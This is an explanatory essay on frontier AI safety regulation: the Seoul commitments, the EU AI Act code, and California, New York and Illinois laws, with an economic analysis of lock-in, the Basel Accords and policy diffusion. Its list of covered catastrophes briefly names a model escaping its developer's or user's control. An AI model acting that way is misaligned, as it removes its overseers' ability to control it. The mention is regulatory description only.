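# Shared frontier AI safety rules across jurisdictions and the cost of departing from them

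## The rules that share one design

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The abilities that make such a model useful to a chemist or a software engineer could also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Since 2023, governments have looked for ways to make the few companies that train these models deal with the worst dangers in advance. Most of the resulting rules start from the same kind of document, a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models.

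These rules share a design, the frontier safety template, which has four fixed parts: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses its models for severe risks and takes measures to reduce them. Most of the laws also require developers to report serious incidents to a public authority. Between May 2024 and July 2026, the template appeared in company pledges at a summit in Seoul, in a European Union code of practice, and in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A G7 reporting scheme includes part of the template.

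### Voluntary commitments

On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organizations had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. More organizations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris that month.

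The text has eight numbered commitments. A signatory company first assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It then sets its own thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It should take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether the model has crossed it. The company must also explain which mitigations will keep risk below the thresholds, and what it will do if they fall short.

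The document's strongest promise covers that last case. Signatories will continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other commitments are milder. Companies will keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, and tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets without a proportionate benefit to society, but they should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

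Under the Seoul promise, the developer sets the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the mitigations suffice. It may also change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains the change in public. No regulator supervises this, and the text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a limited set of vetted organizations because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, regard this decision as consistent with the promise, but note that no authority could have compelled it and that another company might well have chosen differently.

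The G7 scheme is looser still. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. They don't need to have the kind of safety framework agreed in Seoul, and nobody enforces the code.

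### The European Union

The EU's version is backed by a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The Act mostly sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are, but it has a separate category for the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the four duties the Act imposes on their providers: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against digital and physical intrusion.

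The Act leaves open how a company should do these things. The Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds every provider in the category. According to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance some other way. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which made the Seoul pledge, is not on the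 Commission's list of signatories.

A signatory's framework must describe tiers of systemic risk, the safeguards needed at each tier, and when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must also describe who in the company is responsible for what. The company runs a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses again. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It also gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, within five business days of confirming the framework. The company must send the AI Office a separate report on each model before placing it on the market, as the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

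The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model, and models on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Three state laws

California wrote the template into American law with *California SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than a fixed amount of computation. A large frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protection of unreleased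 models from theft, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The New York and Illinois laws repeat the ten topics almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its main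 addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. California caps these at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face them.

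None of the three laws contains the Seoul promise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. The promise can still enter state law indirectly, because a large frontier developer is liable to a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. If that framework commits the company to withhold a model above some threshold, an attorney general can enforce the commitment. But the company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

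| Regime | Applies from | Safety framework | Publication | Risk assessment and mitigation | Incident reports to an authority | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, less sensitive details | Yes | No | No |
| G7 reporting framework | February 2025 (voluntary) | No | Questionnaire answers | Disclosure of practices only | No | No |
| EU AI Act with its code | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Yes, under the code | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Yes | Yes, within 2 to 15 days by severity | No, but outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
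| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Yes, with redactions | As the developer's framework provides | Yes, within 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | Yes, with redactions | As the developer's framework provides | Yes, within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Yes | Yes, with redactions | As the developer's framework provides | Yes, within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Yes, yearly |

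Published summaries of these laws disagree, sometimes on points that matter to a company planning its compliance. CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53, which became operative in January 2026. It also lists a 15-day reporting window for Illinois, but the enacted text sets 72 hours. The law firm Skadden dates the Illinois signing to July 6, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates it to July 7.

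### What the regimes have in common

Despite those slips, Caroli and Mehta's comparison is useful because it puts American, European and industry texts side by side. They compared nine frameworks obligation by obligation, with research through June 2026. Six are state texts: SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. For each, they recorded what a developer must do, which companies and models the text covers, and which risks and disasters it addresses.

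All nine texts include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All but Anthropic's require security measures, and all but the Seoul commitments and the RAISE Act protect whistleblowers. Incident reporting is common in the laws but absent from the two industry texts. SB 1047 included a "kill switch", the power to shut a model down completely, but none of the later state bills did.

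CSIS describes the rules as converging on how to govern a model but diverging on what to govern. The state laws cover catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have caused the incident by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its threshold for covered models is lower too, and the AI Office can designate a model that falls below it. A developer worried that its model might sway an election would have to address that risk in its European framework but could leave it out of its Californian one.

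The finding holds at the level of headings, but it is weaker than the number nine suggests. State legislators wrote six of the nine texts, often working from one another's drafts, and only three of those six are law. The sample has no Asian statute and leaves out the G7 scheme, so it gives limited support to the emerging global baseline that CSIS describes. The duties under a shared heading are also unequal. "Publication" means a full document with redactions in California, but under the EU code it means a public summary, required only where one is needed to assess or reduce risk. The three state laws require a developer's framework to address assessment and mitigation but let the developer set the standard. The comparison does show that a large developer selling in Europe and the United States can use much of the same material for every regulator it answers to.

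### Three ways to depart

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about how uniform the state laws are. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the Illinois act as the third state law built on one "core regulatory template". Skadden's note on the same act, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), described it as part of an emerging "patchwork". Each description is partly right, because the statutes share a framework but differ on audits and deadlines. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center suggests that California, New York and Illinois may together have set a national standard in practice, since many developers are likely to comply with the strictest common rule.

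If companies arrange their work around a common rule, a government that wants a different rule may find the change costly. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have produced a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts texts moved quickly toward California's once it had passed. This shows states adopting a similar rule, but lock-in in the stricter sense means that a rule persists because departure is costly, even where those bound by it would prefer another. Quick copying is consistent with lock-in, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that legislators in several places agree with the rule. It was an easy rule to agree on. The California and New York legislatures both noted in their statutes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

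The cost of departing from the template also depends on the kind of departure. An additive departure keeps the template and adds a duty. Illinois did this by requiring an audit, so a developer can use its Californian framework there but must also hire an auditor. A loosening departure removes or weakens duties, as a legislature would if it repealed incident reporting or let developers keep their frameworks secret. An incompatible departure replaces the template with a different design, so that compliance with one does not count toward the other. Licensing, which OpenAI advocated for powerful models in 2023, could be incompatible if a government ran its own tests before release and ignored the developer's framework. A license that accepted the framework as part of the application would be additive, however strict the tests.

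A state that adds requirements to a shared rule loses little of whatever it gains from sharing it, so Illinois's audit requirement is weak evidence for or against lock-in. If a state loosens its rule alone, little may change, because developers still owe the same documents elsewhere. A common rule should be hardest to leave when the replacement is incompatible with it, but all three state laws already contain a partial way out. Each lets a state agency accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. Evidence for lock-in would have to come from a government that wanted another design but kept this one, or suffered noticeable losses by leaving it, because others were using it.

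## Why a common rule can be costly to leave

A railway that widens its tracks can no longer run trains onto its neighbors' lines, even if the wider track is better. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* uses track gauges to illustrate a network effect: a railway gets more value from a gauge when more of the connecting railways use it. A shared safety rule may work in a similar way. A developer that owes the same safety framework to several governments can write it once, so each government's rule costs the developer less because the other governments have the same rule. A government that leaves the common rule gives up some of this coordination benefit, so it may keep a rule it likes less if the loss is bigger than the gain from a better one.

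### Five jurisdictions and two rules

An example with made-up numbers shows how a group can keep a worse rule because no member gains by leaving on its own. Five jurisdictions share a template that is worth 6 to each of them on its merits, while an incompatible alternative is worth 10. Under either rule, a jurisdiction gains 2 for every other jurisdiction that uses the same one. If all five keep the template, each gets 6 plus four times 2, which is 14. A jurisdiction that switches by itself gets only 10, but if all five switch together, each gets 18.

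| Jurisdictions that move | Each one that moves gets | Each one that stays gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 18 | – |

All five jurisdictions prefer the alternative, but none will adopt it alone, because leaving alone would give it 10 instead of 14. If two leave together, they get 12 each, which is still a loss. Three would break even, and four would gain. "Everyone stays" and "everyone moves" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no jurisdiction gains by changing its choice alone, and the five are in the worse one.

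The general condition is short. Let *a* be the value of the common rule, *b* the value of the alternative, *c* the gain from each other jurisdiction on the same rule, and *n* the number of jurisdictions. Staying pays *a* + *c*(*n* − 1) and leaving alone pays *b*, so a lone departure pays only if

*b* − *a* > *c*(*n* − 1).

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. A jurisdiction would adopt the alternative alone only if the alternative were worth more than 14, over twice as much as the template. If a sixth jurisdiction joined the template, that threshold would rise to 16. For a group of *m* jurisdictions that leave together, the condition is *b* − *a* > *c*(*n* − *m*), so each additional jurisdiction in the group lowers the threshold by *c*. The threshold can be much higher in technology markets. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics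 of these problems, cites a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of the chipmaker Intel, that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times better".

Staying with the common rule is sometimes the better choice, though. Suppose that only one of the five jurisdictions likes the alternative, and values it at 15. It gains 1 by leaving, but the other four lose 2 each, so the group is worse off by 7. Farrell and Klemperer call this kind of error "excess momentum" and argue that both it and too little movement are possible in theory. A high cost of leaving therefore doesn't show that a common rule is bad, or that the governments using it would be better off under a different one.

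An additive departure needs a much smaller improvement to be worthwhile. Suppose one jurisdiction adds an audit to the template, which raises the rule's value to that jurisdiction from 6 to 7, and developers can still reuse nine-tenths of the work they do for the other four. The jurisdiction now gets 7 plus nine-tenths of 8, or 14.2, compared with 14 if it keeps the template unchanged. If a departing jurisdiction keeps a share *k* of the coordination benefit, it needs only *b* − *a* > (1 − *k*)*c*(*n* − 1). With *k* at nine-tenths, the improvement has to be worth more than 0.8, compared with more than 8 for an incompatible rule. Farrell and Klemperer make the same point about technology, where even partial compatibility with the old product lowers inertia. If the theory is right, governments should add duties to the template fairly freely and seldom replace it. A loosening departure also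 loses little of the coordination benefit, since the remaining duties still match everyone else's.

### Why nobody moves first

The example assumes the jurisdictions choose without seeing one another's choices, but real legislatures act in sequence and in public. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that if firms have complete information and identical preferences, their industry can't stay trapped in an inferior standard when a better one is available.

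The argument works backward from the last mover. Suppose the five jurisdictions decide one after another, and the first four have already adopted the alternative. The fifth gets 18 by following them and 6 by staying with the template, so it follows. The fourth can predict this, so once three have moved, it knows it will get 18 by moving and 6 by staying alone. The third and second reason in the same way. The first can therefore leave the template, confident that the others will follow, and raise its payoff from 14 to 18.

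That confidence disappears if the first jurisdiction doesn't know what the others want. If they like the alternative as much as it does, they will follow and it will get 18. If they don't, it will be alone and get 10. Leading is therefore better than staying only if the chance of being followed is greater than one half. Suppose all five like the alternative, but each puts the chance of being followed at 40 percent. Leading is then worth 13.2 on average, less than the 14 from staying, so nobody leads, even though the other four would have followed any one that did. Farrell and Saloner call this outcome "excess inertia" and found that it can occur when information is incomplete.

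Even with good information, the optimistic result is fragile. Farrell and Klemperer find it fairly convincing for two players but much less so for many, because the first mover has to trust a long chain of other people's reasoning, and people are not reliable at that. The first mover may also have to wait for the others. If the other four take three years to follow, it loses 4 a year for those three years and needs another three years at 18 to get back to where it would have been. Farrell and Klemperer compare adopters in this position to penguins on the edge of the ice that all want to dive for fish, even though the first one in is the most likely to be eaten.

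Leaving a common rule is less risky for a large jurisdiction. Suppose one of the five is so large that sharing its rule is worth 6 to each of the others, while sharing a rule with a small jurisdiction is still worth 2. If the large one adopts the alternative, a small one gets at least 16 by following it and at most 12 by staying with the other three small ones. Each small jurisdiction does better by following, regardless of what the other small ones do, so the large one doesn't have to guess whether they will. The European Union or the US federal government should therefore risk much less by departing than Illinois would, but disrupt everyone else much more.

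Governments can also talk to each other before they legislate. Farrell and Klemperer report that talk helps least when the parties disagree about which standard to share, as dissatisfied governments often do. One may want to license frontier models, while another wants no special rules for them. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, study a game in which each of two players gets a private benefit from using its favorite technology and a coordination benefit from matching the other player. If the private benefit is larger, each uses its favorite, which can be worth the loss of compatibility. If the coordination benefit is larger, both want a common standard, but each prefers its own, and they may end up with none. When matching is worth 2 and using one's favorite is worth 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses its favorite three times out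 of four, and they match less than 40 percent of the time.

A common rule may survive because its critics can't agree on a replacement. Governments that are unhappy with it for opposite reasons have no shared alternative to move to. No better outcome exists that all of them would accept, so this is a different problem from the one in the five-jurisdiction example, even though it resembles lock-in.

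### How early choices harden

The example starts with everyone already on the template. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explained how a group could get there by accident. Users arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out a version in which half the newcomers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Suppose a newcomer values their favorite at 10 and the rival at 6, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. Once one technology leads by three adopters, even people who prefer the other will choose it. Because newcomers arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets that lead by luck, and everyone who arrives later picks it too. Arthur showed that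 the winner may not be the better technology, that nobody can predict it from ordinary facts about supply and demand, and that taxes or subsidies can't easily undo the result.

Early movers have a lot of power in such a process. Farrell and Klemperer call one version of this finding the "New Hampshire Theorem", after the state whose early primary gives it unusual influence over US presidential nominations. If American states benefit greatly from coordinating, California's preferences about frontier AI would count for more than New York's only because California legislated first. New York's later alignment with California's SB 53 could be an example of this, or New York may have agreed with the law on its merits.

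Arthur's model fits the spread of a rule better than its persistence, because his adopters choose only once, while a legislature can amend its law every year. The political scientist Paul Pierson addresses persistence in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), which defines path dependence as a process in which the cost of switching to some earlier alternative rises with every step along the path. He takes four sources of rising costs from Arthur, and each has a counterpart in safety regulation. An agency and the companies it supervises pay set-up costs, for example to hire staff and build reporting systems. They learn by doing, which makes the existing rule work better over time. They benefit from coordinating with others who use the rule. They also expect it to last, so they invest in ways that help it last.

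Pierson argues that politics is more prone to this than markets are. Laws bind people who dislike them, and groups in power can change the rules in their own favor. It is also hard to tell whether a policy is working or what would work better, and a legislature that makes a mistake doesn't lose customers to a competitor. Politicians also often have short time horizons. Pierson gives the example of David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". A leader who had to wait six years to break even on a new AI law might think the same way.

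Much of this happens inside a single jurisdiction, so it doesn't show that *sharing* a rule makes it harder to leave. An agency that has learned to handle safety frameworks would resist a new system even if no other government had asked for such frameworks. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs, which arise because a buyer wants its later purchases to fit its earlier ones, from network effects, which arise because it wants to match other buyers. Set-up costs and learning are mostly switching costs. If Illinois kept its audit rule for twenty years because auditors had built a business on it and lobbied the state legislature to keep it, the rule would be path-dependent, but not because of other states.

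Critics doubt that the trap is common. As Pierson recounts, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that path dependence matters only when it is "remediable", meaning that a feasible improvement exists. If people chose as well as they could with what they knew, hindsight doesn't make their choice inefficient. If a feasible improvement exists, investors can profit by backing it, so they should seldom overlook it for long. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. He has the stronger case on statutes, but the critics' demand for a feasible alternative is reasonable. Anyone who says that governments are stuck with the template should be able to name the rule those governments would otherwise have had.

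### Who pays for a mismatch

In the five-jurisdiction example, governments lose 2 for every partner they give up. In practice, most of the direct cost falls on companies, which must hire lawyers, write a second set of documents, run different tests or delay a release. A government feels this cost only to the extent that companies pass it on. They lobby against the new rule, invest elsewhere, or launch a product late or not at all, and then local businesses and voters complain.

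The cost of leaving depends heavily on how much weight governments give to their companies' costs. If governments count only half of what a mismatch costs their companies, the coordination benefit in the example falls from 2 to 1 per partner, staying with the template is worth 10, and a jurisdiction neither gains nor loses by leaving on its own. A government that ignored company costs completely would leave whenever it preferred another rule. A small country may have to give these costs more weight than a large one, because a developer can skip a small market without losing much revenue, while threats to stay out of California or the EU are harder to believe. Not every company wants uniform rules. Simcoe and Watson point out that incompatibility can protect a firm from competition, and a developer that sells only at home might welcome a national rule that is awkward for its foreign rivals.

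The comparison with railways is also limited because a company can write two safety frameworks, while a train runs on one gauge. Farrell and Klemperer note that users who can adopt both of two incompatible products lose less by switching, which weakens lock-in. For paperwork, complying with both rules mainly takes staff time, which a large frontier developer can spare. A mismatch should cause more difficulty where two rules place conflicting requirements on the model itself, for instance if one government required a test or safeguard that another forbade.

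### The Basel Accords and the risk of sharing a mistake

Bank regulators have shared a rule since 1988, when the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors, issued its first accord. The accord sets how much capital an international bank must hold to absorb losses, with more required for riskier assets. The committee wanted to make banking more stable and to stop countries from giving their own banks an advantage through laxer rules.

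Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019) that the shared rule helped to spread the financial crisis of 2008. In a lecture reported in the Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015), Romano said, "When regulation harmonizes, flawed policies can magnify systemic risk." Before the crisis, a bank needed $80 of capital to make a $1,000 business loan and $40 for a $1,000 mortgage, but only $16 to hold $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by mortgages. Banks in many countries responded to the same incentive to hold these securities. Just before the crisis, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of dollar-funded, asset-backed short-term debt, and non-US banks accounted for $412 billion of it. When American borrowers with poor credit began to default, lenders stopped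 renewing such debt, and banks around the world got into trouble at the same time.

Romano also complains that the common rule was hard to correct. Low capital requirements for mortgages made some sense in the 1980s, when most borrowers had good credit. By the mid-2000s many of the mortgages behind the securities were much riskier, but the requirements hadn't changed. Romano suggests that regulators may have held back partly because they knew how cumbersome it would be to get many countries to agree on a revision. The revisions after the crisis raised capital requirements but kept the preference for mortgages.

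The case shows that a shared rule can spread an error even if every member is free to leave, but it is weaker evidence of lock-in than it first looks. Romano concedes that American regulators could have acted alone, since they had always imposed a limit on bank borrowing on top of the Basel rules. They didn't, because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes and central bankers disagreed about whether to act against a bubble before it burst. A separate American rule had let US banks rely on credit ratings when they calculated capital for these securities. The rule therefore survived in the United States, where the crisis began, largely because the government liked its effects.

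To allow for errors, Romano would make it easier to depart from the rule openly, a proposal she sets out in full in her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). A country that wanted to depart from Basel would submit its plan for peer review. If the reviewers approved the plan, they would monitor its effect on the global system and withdraw permission if it raised systemic risk. A country might, for example, replace the risk-based requirement with a simple cap on borrowing. Regulators would learn from the comparison, and fewer banks would make the same mistake at once. The procedure would remove the stigma of leaving and some of the uncertainty, but banks would still have to comply with two rules. The decision would also rest with other Basel members, who may be no quicker to approve an exception than to revise the accord.

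Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, share Romano's worry but would address it within the common rule. They argue that supervisors who spread "best practice" push banks toward the same risk models, so they all react to a shock in the same way. They would require more capital from banks whose profits or share prices move closely with the rest of the sector. Banks would still have a reason to differ even if every country adopted that rule.

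Defenders of harmonization begin with the need for a level playing field. If one country lets its banks hold less capital, those banks can lend more cheaply than foreign competitors, which puts pressure on other countries to loosen their rules too. Hessenmüller (2026), in *Competitiveness and resilience*, writes that countries' diverging adoption of Basel III, the latest standards, is raising banks' operating burden, complicating compliance and distorting competition. He is an executive at Standard Chartered, an international bank, and so speaks for the kind of firm that gains most from uniform rules, but his complaint does show that the costs of mismatched rules are real to those who pay them. Rebecca Christie, in *Basel Under Siege*, asks whether the idea of a level playing field could survive if the United States pulled back from the next phase of Basel. This is the problem of the large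 player again, since an American exception might bring down the system while a small country's would not.

Neither side has shown what a departure would cost in general, and Basel's wide adoption doesn't show it either. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) points out that many governments apply Basel standards that they had no influence on and that were written with other countries' banks in mind. These governments may have thought the rules were good, or feared what would happen to their banks without them.

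Romano's warning only partly applies to AI rules. The danger in Basel came from a number that made the same assets cheap for every bank to hold. Romano accepts that a common rule that didn't steer banks toward particular assets, such as a simple cap on borrowing, would be less likely to make them fail together. The frontier safety template is closer to that kind of rule, because developers write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds. It could still spread an error through its shared definitions. If the state laws all describe the same few catastrophes and the next serious harm is of another kind, companies everywhere may have prepared for the wrong thing.

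### Telling lock-in from agreement

Farrell and Klemperer warn that excess inertia is hard to prove by asking whether the outcome was efficient, because nobody can observe how the alternative would have turned out. It is easier to look at what governments wanted and did. Showing lock-in requires finding a government that wanted to replace the common rule, could have done so, and held back because its new rule wouldn't have matched everyone else's.

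The best evidence that a government wanted to change is a bill or official proposal with a different design, preferably from before anyone raised the problem of mismatch. General complaints about foreign rules are weak evidence, and so is a demand for one more duty.

Whether a jurisdiction could have changed its rule depends partly on law and votes. A state whose rule is subject to federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, may have no choice. If a bill fails because most legislators oppose it, its failure reflects their disagreement with it. Pierson's status quo bias can also mislead here, since many political institutions make any change difficult, and a popular bill can die in committee for reasons unrelated to other jurisdictions.

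The reason for holding back is the hardest part to establish. Companies that dislike a rule on its merits have a motive to complain about a patchwork of rules instead, because that sounds better than complaining about safety. One check is to ask whether a company would accept the new rule if every jurisdiction adopted it. If it would still object, the mismatch between jurisdictions is not its main concern. Officials' explanations need similar scrutiny, because a minister who has changed their mind about a rule may find it easier to blame neighboring jurisdictions.

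When it is unclear why a government keeps the template, the timing of its departure can help explain it. Simcoe and Watson face a similar problem with firms, which may avoid a standard because they want to be incompatible or because they prefer another technology. They suggest watching what a firm does when its rival changes course. Similarly, if a government says for years that it wants a different rule but keeps the template until soon after a large neighbor drops it, the cost of leaving may have held it back. The government might instead have learned something from its neighbor, a form of policy diffusion, so its earlier statements matter as evidence that it already wanted a different rule. If a government drops the template while its neighbors keep it, and companies go on investing and releasing their models there as before, the cost of leaving was probably small.

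## How the design spread from one text to the next

Governments copy one another's laws for several reasons, and the reason affects how easily they later drop what they copied. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) distinguishes four mechanisms of policy diffusion: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. In each, one government's earlier choice affects another's. The paper's null hypothesis is that governments choose independently and arrive at similar rules only because they face similar conditions.

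### Reasons to copy and reasons to stop

A government that learns from another adopts a rule because it has seen the rule work there. It should keep the rule until it sees evidence, at home or elsewhere, that the rule has failed. *Failures* (2016), Volden's study of American welfare-to-work programs between 1997 and 2002, found that a state was much more likely to abandon a failing policy if it had also failed in another state. Legislators will find it harder to learn whether frontier AI laws work, because the catastrophes these laws address are rare. A year without one could mean that the safety frameworks worked or that there was no danger that year. Simmons and colleagues note that governments may want strong evidence before making a costly change with uncertain benefits. A rule adopted this way could therefore last a long time without anyone being sure that it works.

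Governments also compete for investment and export sales. A strict rule can survive this competition as long as rival governments' rules are equally strict. Once one government loosens its rule and attracts investment, the others have a strong incentive to follow, even if investors are wrong about the looser rule's advantages. But competition can also keep a rule in place if companies prefer to invest where the rules match those they already follow elsewhere. The effect of competition on the frontier safety template depends on whether developers care more about lenient rules or uniform ones.

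Under coercion, a powerful government or institution makes a weaker government adopt a rule, for instance by attaching conditions to a loan. A government that never wanted the rule will probably drop it soon after the pressure ends. Simmons and colleagues also describe a softer version, in which a powerful country's choice becomes a focal point, the option that each government expects the others to settle on. They give the Basel Accord as an example. The powerful country doesn't need to threaten anyone, because a government that left would be out of step with the rest. This is close to lock-in, but the rule may not last if the powerful country stops supporting it.

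Emulation means copying a rule to resemble an admired government or to follow what experts consider proper. Simmons and colleagues cite research by Strang and Chang on labor treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. A government that adopts a rule mainly for show has little reason to defend it once it is no longer fashionable. The government may not bother to repeal the rule either, since an unenforced rule imposes little burden.

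These mechanisms are hard to tell apart in practice. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate them using data on smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population that already lived under a local restriction, and competition by the relative size of nearby cities without one. They measured imitation, their word for emulation, by whether the nearest bigger city had restricted smoking, and coercion by state laws, including those that barred cities from passing their own.

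A city was three times as likely to adopt a smoking restriction in a given year if the nearest bigger city already had one. But the estimated effect fell by more than half when Shipan and Volden controlled for the other mechanisms, mainly because much of the apparent imitation was learning. The effect of imitation also faded faster than that of learning or competition. State preemption cut the odds that a city would adopt a restriction by 94 percent. Cities rarely repealed restrictions, so the data can't show which mechanism makes a rule last.

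### Companies as carriers

A rule can also spread abroad without any foreign government adopting it. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the European Union is the only jurisdiction able to spread its rules this way across many areas of law, from privacy to the environment. A company selling in Europe must follow European rules, and it follows them everywhere if making a separate version for other countries would cost more than it saved.

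*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out the conditions under which companies follow one jurisdiction's rules in other jurisdictions too. The jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers, rather than to capital, which a company can shift to another country. It must also be hard for the company to vary its product or conduct by country. Scholars had already described a "California effect" within the United States, in which companies that wanted to sell in California met its strict standards in all their production.

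Bradford calls this the *de facto* Brussels effect. It becomes *de jure* when other governments write the rule into their own laws. Exporters that already comply often lobby for such laws so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. If a developer trains one model for the whole world, the results of a safety test it runs for Europe also apply to the model it sells elsewhere. A framework published on a website is public in every country. But a developer's reports to the EU's AI Office are easier to confine to Europe. If companies follow the EU's rule everywhere and the EU then loosens it, they can cut back wherever local law allows.

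Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected both kinds of effect for parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal. They focused on the uses that the proposal classed as high-risk, such as AI in medical devices, because it did not yet contain specific duties for general-purpose models. They thought other governments might copy the EU because its rules seemed good, because the EU promoted them abroad, or because local companies already complied. They considered China more likely to do so than the United States. They also suggested that California's AI rules might influence federal law.

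### From company policies to state law

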